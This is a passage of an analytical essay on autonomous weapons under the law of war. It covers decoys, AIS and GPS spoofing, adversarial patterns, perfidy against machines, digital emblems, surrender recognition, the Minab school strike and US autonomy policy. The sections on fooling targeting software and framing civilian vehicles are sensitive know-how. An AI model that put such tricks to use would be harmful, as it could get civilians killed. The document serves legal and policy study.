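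Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic recognition create a need for "good enough" decoys, as long as troops support them with other deception. To fool a weapon with automatic recognition, a decoy has to match the weapon's target profile, but it may not need to convince a human analyst who looks closely.

False radio signals can deceive a system without changing how anything looks. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no built-in way to verify that a message is genuine. In June 2021, public AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. A targeting system that relied on AIS alone would have accepted the false tracks,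 and it would also accept a message that identified a ferry as a warship.

False satellite navigation signals make a receiver report the wrong position. In June 2017, navigation equipment on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport. If a commander relies on geographical limits to protect civilians, the same problem could cause a weapon to leave the approved area and attack civilians outside it, while its records showed that it had stayed inside.

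### Lawful ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. Striped lorries, tyres on bombers and a plywood fighter are therefore all lawful. According to Price (2020), a deception is a lawful ruse if it is not perfidious and breaks no other specific rule.

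Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intention of betraying that trust. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Pretending to surrender is the classic example. The United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol, dispute which kinds of harm the prohibition covers.

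Article 38 separately prohibits improper use of the red cross and other recognised protective emblems and signals, whether or not anyone is harmed. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition lorry breaches Article 38 even if the lorry only drives past the enemy. If the crew use the disguise to get close and open fire, they also commit perfidy.

Framing is not perfidy, because the deceiver is not claiming protection for anyone. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack*, an article on countermeasures against artificial intelligence, considers who controls a weapon that a pattern has misdirected. A hacker who takes over a weapon and redirects it is carrying out the attack. Placing a pattern is harder to classify, because the commander still controls the weapon in the ordinary sense, but the person who placed the pattern has in effect picked the victim. If that person wanted the civilian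 to die, there is a strong case for treating the act as an attack on a civilian.

Under Article 51(8), the enemy's violations do not release a commander from the duty to take precautions. A commander deceived by a wholly unexpected trick may still have acted lawfully, because lawfulness depends on the information reasonably available. But published tests have now made the risk from patterns and decoys known, so commanders and weapons reviewers need to ask whether their own system is vulnerable. The duty to verify also continues after launch. If nobody can observe the target or cancel the strike, nobody can act on a late sign that the enemy has planted the evidence.

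### Whether a machine can have its confidence betrayed

The definition of perfidy refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, tests this wording with an imaginary convoy whose vehicles transmit humanitarian codes and move like a medical evacuation. A surveillance system classifies them as medical and a linked weapon system holds fire, without any person looking at a false emblem or trusting anyone. The vehicles are actually unmanned carriers, which then release loitering munitions that kill the defenders.

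On a strict reading, this is not perfidy, because software calculates a score and does not believe anything. White and colleagues prefer to ask whether the signal caused the system to give the protection the law requires. They warn that the strict reading would create a "compliance paradox" in which weapons that more reliably spared medical vehicles would be easier to exploit, giving armies a reason to build weapons that ignored protective signals.

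Their conclusion is convincing for the convoy, and it does not require attributing beliefs to a machine. The commander who set the weapon to spare medical vehicles was relying on those codes in advance. The enemy betrayed the commander's confidence, even if the commander was unaware of the deception at the time. False use of a recognised medical signal would in any case breach Article 38, which does not mention belief.

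The argument is harder to apply when there is no recognised signal. The Lieber Institute article imagines a transmission that sounds like random noise to people but causes software to report a medical convoy. It would treat deliberate use of such noise as perfidy too. But a deceiver may not know what label the enemy's software will produce. A pattern that keeps the software from recognising a lorry is camouflage, but the same pattern might make a later version report an ambulance. The pattern's legality cannot sensibly change with every update, so it has to depend on the deceiver's intention. Proving that intention could require access to the deceiving system and its design records, which few armies would hand over. The article also leaves open what should happen when a learning system discovers such a trick without its designers intending it.

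### The digital emblem

A machine-readable protective sign that was hard to forge would reduce the temptation to ignore such signs. The ICRC has been working on one for computer networks since 2020. Its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the digital emblem would mark the digital infrastructure of hospitals and humanitarian organisations, so that people conducting cyber operations could recognise it as protected. The emblem is not designed to help drones identify ambulances.

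The Red Cross emblem is simple because medics had to reproduce it quickly in war, but that simplicity also makes it easy to fake. In a post on the ICRC's blog, its advisers D'Cunha and Vignati trace the digital emblem to the light and radio signals that Additional Protocol I introduced for medical transport in 1977. They want no central body to control who displays the emblem. They also require that anyone can check it without alerting its owner, because an attacker who had to reveal himself might not check.

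The ICRC has chosen a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). According to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*, ADEM uses cryptographic certificates as markers. A hospital signs its emblem with a secret key, and anyone can use a matching public key to check that the hospital issued it and that nobody has altered it. Because an impostor could also create a key, an authority such as a government signs the hospital's key to endorse it. Whoever checks the emblem decides which authorities to trust.

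A valid signature shows who vouches for the emblem, but the hospital's server could still have a military use, or someone could have stolen the key. If engineers extended signed emblems to vehicles, they would also have to stop an enemy from recording a real ambulance's signal and replaying it from an armoured car. Most civilians would never have an emblem, so the lack of one could not count as permission for a weapon to attack.

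The project is still at an early stage. *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (Burkhalter, 2026) reports that the ICRC has unveiled a prototype and expects testing and refinement to take several years. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, began formal work in July 2025. Its list of requirements, *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft a year later. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has scheduled a technical report for January 2028 (ITU, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*). The ICRC then wants states to add the emblem to the law of war.

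### Human observers and extra sensors

People fall for deception too. The stripes on Russian lorries resemble a scheme that the Royal Navy adopted in 1917 to mislead German submarine officers. Software may resist some tricks better than people do, since it has no fear or pity for an enemy to exploit. But people and software tend to be fooled by different things. For example, a sentry would probably investigate a giggling box, and almost anyone can tell a turtle from a rifle.

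Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) point out in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that the debate over human control of weapons had scarcely considered this kind of deliberate exploitation until recently. The risk of such exploitation strengthens the case for a human check if the person sees the picture and not just the software's label. It strengthens the case less for decoy drones on a radar screen, because the crew and the software have the same poor information.

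Additional sensors can expose some tricks. Newdick notes that paint may not affect infrared cameras. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the camouflage's effect depends partly on how a drone combines optical and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

How the designer combines the sensors determines which deception becomes harder. If a weapon attacks only when its optical and thermal cameras both detect a tank, an enemy can hide a tank by fooling either camera, but must fool both to make a bus look like a tank. If one detection is enough, the enemy must fool both cameras to hide the tank, but only one to get the bus attacked. Requiring agreement is therefore better for civilians. With protective signs, requiring agreement is worse for them. A weapon that spares anything with one such sign is easy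 to fool, but one that requires two may attack an ambulance with a broken transmitter.

Disagreement between sensors can also serve as a warning. If the system recognises a lorry in the thermal image but nothing in the optical image, an operator could look more closely. A weapon with no operator would need a rule for such cases, which the enemy could also learn.

### One trick against many copies

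A trick that fools one drone can fool every other drone that runs the same software and receives the same image. The Lieber Institute article treats this as a new feature of deception by machines, which can also repeat a successful trick across many of their own platforms.

Real drones rarely see identical pictures. The results from Shrestha and colleagues suggest that a change of height or angle can stop a pattern from working even when the software is the same. Different software may still make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues made a digital pattern against one detector and found that it also cut the confidence of a further-trained version from 0.96 to 0.36. The pattern had less effect on a much smaller detector of a newer type that had received the same kind of extra training, cutting its confidence from 0.66 to 0.55. Companies that build on the same publicly available model may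 therefore share its weaknesses without knowing it.

An update can fix every copy at once too, but only after someone has noticed the trick. An enemy with a good trick has reason to save it for an important battle, and tests before then would not reveal the problem.

Using varied software makes it harder to hide a military target but can make it easier to frame a civilian one. Suppose a pattern on a civilian lorry has a 10 per cent chance of fooling a given program into attacking, and ten drones fly over. If all ten run the same program and see the same view, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, and if one attacks, they all do. If they run ten programs whose errors are independent, they are extremely unlikely to all be fooled, but the chance that at least one attacks rises to 65 per cent. The varied fleet is safer for the lorry driver only if several programs must agree before any drone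 may fire.

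## Status that changes before the strike

A weapon can classify its target correctly and still kill someone the law protects if the target's status has changed since the last check. A soldier may drop his rifle and raise his hands. A civilian who was laying a mine may have gone home, which ends his direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A person's status can change within seconds. The status of a building usually changes more slowly, but years may pass before anyone updates the records.

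### The duty not to attack and the duty to stop

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is recognised, or who in the circumstances "should be recognized", as hors de combat. It covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who are unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

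An attacker cannot defend himself simply by saying he failed to notice, because the article includes the words "should be recognized". A rifleman who shoots a man with raised hands a few metres away breaches the article even if he was too careless to look. When a weapon selects its own target, there may be no one watching, so the question becomes what its user should have foreseen before launching it.

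Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty helps only if someone is still receiving information and can stop the weapon. The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own, and that a commander cannot excuse a failure to intervene by pointing to the weapon's speed. If it was feasible to use another weapon that would have allowed a person to intervene, the law may require the commander to choose that weapon.

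### From the last check to the impact

The age of the information at impact is the time from the last check to the launch plus the flight time. If an operator is still watching the weapon after launch, the last check can come during the flight.

| Case | Time from last check to impact | Who could notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with live video and a working link | Seconds | The operator, until it is too late to turn the drone away |
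| Munition that has lost its link | All the time since the link failed | Nobody, unless the munition's own sensors can detect it |
| Target from a stored list | Days to years, plus the flight | Anyone who looks at the site again before launch |

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 100 metres to its target in five seconds. In that time the operator has to see the raised hands, recognise them as a surrender and steer away. So even the best of the three cases leaves a short period in which a surrender comes too late.

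In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow cites public figures suggesting that the American Mk 48 torpedo might run for as long as 40 minutes at maximum range. A ship could surrender in that time. Sparrow concludes that sinking the ship with a torpedo that nobody can recall would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the ship had given no sign of surrender at launch.

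Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" when a person has observed the possible targets just before launch and the weapon has little time to act independently. An unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is on a "long leash". It is more likely to meet a crew that has surrendered, and no person has checked whether the particular ship it attacks has done so. A commander might calculate before launch that this risk is small. Sparrow doubts that the calculation is enough if the duty to take precautions is owed to each person in danger, though he does not settle whether it is.

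### Signs of surrender

According to Nathan Wood's summary in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol lists several accepted ways of surrendering. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, show a white flag or say that they surrender, and ships can lower their flags. According to Sparrow, tank crews typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag as its crew comes out on deck.

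No single sign has the same meaning everywhere. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The commentary says that a pilot can surrender by waggling the aircraft's wings, but Sparrow finds no widely agreed way to surrender in air-to-air combat.

Sparrow considers giving every military unit an electronic beacon that broadcasts an agreed surrender signal. Ships, aircraft and armoured units could probably carry one, but militias and many infantry soldiers would not. If weapons recognised only the beacon, a soldier whose beacon had broken could no longer surrender to them. Requiring weapons to recognise raised hands and white flags as well would bring back the original problem of identifying those signals.

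Another proposal would let autonomous weapons attack only units that are firing, since those units have clearly not surrendered. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when such a weapon came near, a tactic Sparrow considers entirely legitimate. The weapon could still suppress enemy fire, but it could not attack troops who were advancing or holding a position without firing.

### Surrendering to drones and robots in Ukraine

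In late 2022 Ukraine's armed forces published a video explaining to Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut used gestures to plead for his life with the Ukrainian drone attacking him. The drone's operators spared him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines.

Soldiers have since surrendered to ground robots too. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that it had captured a position and its surviving defenders in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and ground robots. After one robot carrying explosives struck the position and another approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. Footage released in January 2026 showed three Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a machine gun.

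These cases show that people can surrender to an unmanned machine, but not that a machine can recognise surrender by itself. Ukrainian operators were watching through cameras, and in the Bakhmut case they understood gestures that no manual prescribes. These are also the successful cases, which Ukraine has good reason to publicise. Nobody knows how many soldiers tried to surrender to a drone whose operator did not notice or did not stop.

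A drone cannot take a prisoner into custody, so it has to escort him to soldiers who can. Sparrow points out that if no such soldiers are near, people who surrender to a machine and wait a reasonable time might be entitled to rejoin the fighting, because nobody has captured them. Their enemies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

### Feigned surrender

Sparrow argues that a weapon that always spared people with raised hands would invite perfidy. Troops could raise their hands whenever it approached and start fighting again when it moved away. If the weapon kept no recording, or the enemy destroyed it, the trick might never be discovered.

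A human soldier may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering if he has reasonable grounds to think they are pretending. A machine could detect that a group had opened fire after raising its hands, but Sparrow thinks that is not enough to justify ignoring the group's next surrender. The fighters might not have meant the first gesture as a surrender, or they might be sincere this time.

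A weapon could be programmed to accept every apparent surrender until someone resumes fighting. An army that used it would sometimes lose the weapon or let fighters escape. But if infantry were advancing behind the weapon, a false surrender could get soldiers killed, so the commander would have a strong reason to want a person to judge whether surrenders were real.

### Whether recognising surrender requires understanding intentions

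Sparrow mainly argues that recognising surrender requires recognising intentions. The signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, and the two sides may understand them differently, so there is no universal list of gestures to match against. He says a surrendering soldier has three intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to have the enemy perceive this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. People are very good at reading such intentions, but Sparrow expected machines to struggle with them for decades.

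Wood replies that this requires more than the law does. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the soldier has to make his intention clear and the attacker has no duty to guess at it. The recognised signs of surrender also usually make the person less able to fight, as putting down a weapon does. Someone who keeps firing while waving a white flag remains a lawful target. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise this outward behaviour, and he notes reports that some South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender and detect several signs of it.

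Wood is right that the text of the law does not require an attacker to spare a man who secretly wishes to give up. But a person can understand a sign of surrender that matches nothing in a weapon's software. The ICRC points out that sensors may register similar movements from a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands and from one who lifts his rifle to shoot. The soldier at Bakhmut improvised his gestures, and the group in Kharkiv wrote on cardboard. The operators understood them, but a weapon that recognised only raised hands and white flags might have killed them.

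Sparrow's technical argument has weakened since 2015. Current vision-language models can read a cardboard sign and describe what people in a picture are doing, so a weapon might not need a fixed list of gestures. Testing would have to show whether such a model could do this quickly enough, through smoke and from a moving drone. Armed forces have not published how often their weapons fail to recognize a surrender.

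Those rates would need a standard to meet. Sparrow discusses three possibilities: matching what soldiers actually achieve, matching what careful soldiers would achieve, and coming close to perfection. Someone who mainly wants fewer deaths has reason to accept the first, since a machine that did better than real soldiers would save lives. Someone who thinks each surrendered soldier has a right to protection would ask for at least the second. The phrase "should be recognized" best fits the second standard, because it refers to what a careful person would have noticed, so the ordinary negligence of war is no excuse.

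### Wounds that give no signal

An unconscious soldier cannot express anything, so Wood's argument about clear signs does not cover him. Article 41 protects him because he cannot defend himself. According to the ICRC, other incapacitated soldiers may writhe, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy in search of medical help. An observer could mistake some of these movements for an attack.

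A wound alone does not protect a soldier from attack. Wood stresses that a badly injured soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. The attacker therefore needs to know what the soldier can still do, and visible injuries such as bleeding or a missing limb do not always show this. A soldier lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious, asleep, hiding or waiting for a better shot. He remains a lawful target unless he is unconscious.

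Wood ties the required care to what an attacker can find out, so he thinks a weapon with poor sensors may still be lawful for some missions. But because the Protocol forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, he concludes that an autonomous weapon arguably needs at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat. Without that ability, its user must restrict it, for example to a single strike, so that it cannot return to kill the people it has wounded.

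The ICRC similarly says that a commander who sends a swarm of drones that cannot recognise the wounded may be denying quarter, which means refusing to leave survivors. The first drone may injure a soldier and the next may kill him as he lies wounded. The first strike itself causes the change of status, so the commander can hardly call that change unforeseeable.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside or within a Revolutionary Guard naval site, in a building whose use had changed years earlier. Tomahawk missiles, the type reported to have hit the school, fly to targets that people assign, and the targeting software in use supported human decisions, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

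Counts of the dead differ. Reuters (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador as saying that 150 students died, while Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported at least 175 deaths. A Bloomberg investigation in September counted at least 123 children among the dead.

Evidence that the United States was responsible appeared quickly. By 11 March an internal military investigation had pointed to US forces. The New York Times (2026) matched satellite images, social media posts and videos to a precision strike on the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base. Two sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data might have caused the strike on the school.

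According to later reports, the US military had classified the building as part of a naval facility before it became a school. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises American newspaper reports. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

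The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had issued repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that is true, it matters legally, because officials who had received such warnings could not easily argue that the available information gave them no reason to check.

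### The disputed part of artificial intelligence

The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to choose targets in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a decision-support program that combines data, identifies priority targets and helps to select weapons. The system also incorporated Claude, an Anthropic language model. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure does not establish how the school became a target.

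Early reports mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a list US Central Command had built up over decades. People would normally recheck such a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. Nobody has established whether they did so at Minab.

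Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because new walls and a separate entrance were visible from space and a web search could have found the school. Software that compared current images with old ones might well have caught the mistake. But under the procedure his sources describe, people would request that comparison only if they were already suspicious, and reviewers looking at an old picture had little reason to be.

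In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The newsletter's headline mentions only AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

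The accounts are largely compatible. People let the entry go out of date, and software may then have helped them approve it, along with many others, too fast for anyone to notice that it was outdated. To determine how much Maven contributed, investigators would need to find out whether it recommended the school, whether it showed reviewers the age of the imagery, and how long reviewers spent on the target.

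The public has not seen official findings that answer these questions. Lawmakers said the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April, but KEYT carried a CNN report in July that Central Command was still holding it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a renewed demand for publication on 13 July. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reported that the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

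### Expiry dates and fresh checks

One remedy is to give each entry in a target database an expiry date. Suppose that 1 per cent of the sites on a list of 1,000 become protected each year. After seven years without checks, about 68 entries would be wrong. With a reliable check every year, the number would never rise much above 10. The time between checks should depend on the target, since a runway is likely to remain a runway for years, while troops may leave a hotel overnight.

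The warnings reported at Minab suggest that an expiry date needs to block an attack, because officials in a hurry can dismiss a reminder. An expired target would stay off the approved list until an analyst had examined recent evidence and recorded its date. This would restrict commanders most at the start of a war, when they want to hit many targets at once, before the enemy moves or hides. Some valuable targets would be unavailable because nobody had renewed them in time. Commanders would also be tempted to renew entries in bulk without a proper review of the evidence for each target.

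A fresh check just before release can catch changes since the last renewal, but only if it uses new information. If ten reviewers look at the same seven-year-old photograph, none of them can see a change made six years ago. New images require satellites or aircraft, clouds may block the view, and a drone sent to look may alert the enemy or be shot down. The delay often matters little for a fixed building, but a mobile missile launcher may leave before the check is complete.

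### Cancellation links and what happens when they fail

If a target's status changes after launch, an operator with a link to the weapon can still cancel the strike. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight by satellite, for example. Such a link would have saved the school only if someone had discovered the mistake during the flight, so a link is most useful together with live video or another source of new information. But radio signals can reveal an operator's position, an enemy can jam them, and someone has to keep watching.

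Sparrow considers the stricter rule that a person must approve every attack. He argues that requiring approval only when the weapon's confidence is low would not be enough, because it could have high confidence and still miss a soldier's surrender. But a weapon that always needed approval could not attack when communications fail or events move too fast for a person to respond, and these situations are two of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons.

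Designers also have to decide what the weapon does if the link fails. If it continues, nobody can correct the status it acts on. If it cancels by default, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. Some drones in Ukraine avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

Cancelling a strike safely is also difficult. If users cannot deactivate a weapon, the ICRC wants it to have an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose. A drone that blows itself up over a street may kill the people below, and one that lands with a live warhead becomes a hazard like a mine. Before launch, the commander would need to choose a safe place for the drone to come down.

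The best default for a weapon that loses its link to its operator depends on how likely the target's status is to change and how much harm cancelling the attack could do. A gun defending a ship against an incoming missile should keep firing, because the missile's status will not change and the crew may die if the gun stops. A drone searching for infantry should cancel its attack, because its next target may be wounded or trying to surrender, and nobody would be able to call the drone off. Its user would lose some drones and let some fighters escape whenever the enemy jammed the link.

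## Human judgment at the point of targeting

An operator who can call off a strike has the last chance to correct a mistake about a target's status. Before then, other people have written the target profile and activated the weapon for a set area and length of time. In some systems a person also approves each target. These people know different things, so a careful decision at one point does not make up for a missing decision at another.

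### Four places for a human decision

| Decision | What the person can know | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the target profile | Test results, average error rates, the law on that class of target | Where armies will use the weapon, and against whom |
| Activating the weapon for an area and time | The place, the weather, recent intelligence about civilians | Which people and objects will match the profile |
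| Approving each target | How this person or object looks now, plus any other evidence on file | Whatever the sensors and files have missed |
| Supervising with power to stop | The same, while the link works, and what the weapon has already hit | Whatever happens while the supervisor is watching something else |

The engineers, lawyers and officers who write a profile may have months to do it. They can study the test results for the drone that looks for rifles and decide to leave out pistols, but they don't know whether it will fly over a trench or a market. The commander who activates the drone should know that, so activation is the best moment to estimate the base rate.

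A commander's knowledge also goes out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks 20 minutes after aircraft spotted the tanks. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the aircraft saw them, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A tank the drones find there might belong to a different unit, or even to the brigade's own side.

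An approver and a supervisor may watch the same video, but a weapon holds fire if its approver does nothing and attacks if its supervisor does nothing, as the Patriot batteries in Iraq did in automatic mode. Supervision also gets harder as the number of weapons grows. Someone supervising ten drones that each select a target every two minutes faces a new decision every 12 seconds on average.

Just Security reports that the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An army could remove that step without buying a different drone.

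Conn and colleagues propose a "chain of responsibility", in which everyone who works on a system has a duty to make their own part reasonably safe. After a wrongful strike, investigators would examine the whole chain, from design to use. That would stop the people who wrote a bad profile from leaving all the blame with the operator, but it would not give the operator any more information at the time of the strike.

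### Directive 3000.09

American policy leaves the choice among these four decisions largely open. The latest published version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. In 2016 US diplomats said it was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. Several states want binding treaty language on human judgment and control instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

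The directive does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the human judgment it requires concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. If the directive did require approval of each target, it would contradict itself, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that by its definition need no operator after activation.

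Its firmest requirements concern the earlier decisions. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will finish its attacks within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and must give clear feedback on the system's status. These rules set no minimum time for looking at a target.

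Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. A substantial change to the software or the intended targets restarts the process. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on objects, so an autonomous drone that targeted riflemen would need the senior review.

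That protection is limited. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review for an "urgent military need", and that as of 2019 the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through it. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that only recommends targets.

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). As of early December, the 2023 version appeared to be the latest public text, though the Pentagon may have replaced it without an announcement.

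Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has also been working on rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The House version would direct the Pentagon to update the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and that summer it was uncertain whether either would become law.

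### What a reviewer adds

Suppose an army has a person approve each target. In the area with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, the imagined drone flagged 45 fighters and 19 civilians, a precision of 70 per cent. The table shows what different reviewers would do with those 64 flags.

| Reviewer | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Approves 95% of fighters, rejects 80% of civilians | 43 | 4 | 92% |
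| Approves 95% of everything | 43 | 18 | 70% |
| Approves half of everything | 22.5 | 9.5 | 70% |
| Approves 95% of fighters, rejects 30% of civilians | 43 | 13 | 76% |

The reviewers in the second and third rows each let about two fighters go, but the careful reviewer in the second row prevents about 15 wrongful attacks and the other prevents one. Both formally approved every strike, so a report that a human authorised each one would not distinguish between them.

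Precision improves only if the reviewer approves a larger share of the fighters than of the civilians. The careful reviewer approves 95 per cent of the fighters and 20 per cent of the civilians, a ratio of 4.75, which raises the number of fighters per civilian from 2.4 among the flags to about 11 after the review. The reviewer who approves half of everything has a ratio of 1, so precision stays the same. An army would be wrong to cite that reviewer's random rejections as proof of careful checking, though they would have spared some civilians.

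The last row is probably closer to reality than the second when the reviewer sees only the drone's own picture. The 19 civilians are those the software misclassified because they looked enough like fighters, not a random sample, and a person looking at the same blurred shape may make the same mistake. A reviewer who rejected 80 per cent of civilians as targets when training on ordinary pictures could do much worse on these.

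Even the careful reviewer can't make up for a badly chosen area. Where only 10 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the drone flagged 9 fighters and about 20 civilians. Careful review would raise precision from 31 to 68 per cent, but nearly a third of the people approved for attack would still be civilians.

An army can find out which kind of reviewer it has by adding test cases whose answers it already knows. If 20 of those cases are civilians, the careful reviewer would reject about 16 and the one who approves 95 per cent of everything would reject about one. Approval records from real operations can't show the difference, because nobody knows the true status of most people on the list.

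### Experiments on reliance

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because a machine gave it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, and some then received a suggestion said to come from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

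Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and far more people have used AI since the study, so the sizes of these groups have surely changed. The result still gives armies a reason to worry about short courses that make operators comfortable with a system without teaching them when it fails.

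Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated targeting decisions in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants playing drone operators saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then classified one of the pictures without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their decisions. When it disagreed, they reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

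Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this. The pictures went by quickly, and someone who is unsure may reasonably assume that a machine saw more. But participants could check the robot only against a fading memory. An officer who receives a name and a score without the underlying evidence has similarly little to check them against.

Automated advice can also mislead professionals who have more time. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small, and it had no group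 working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when flagging an error meant the extra work of correcting it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes.

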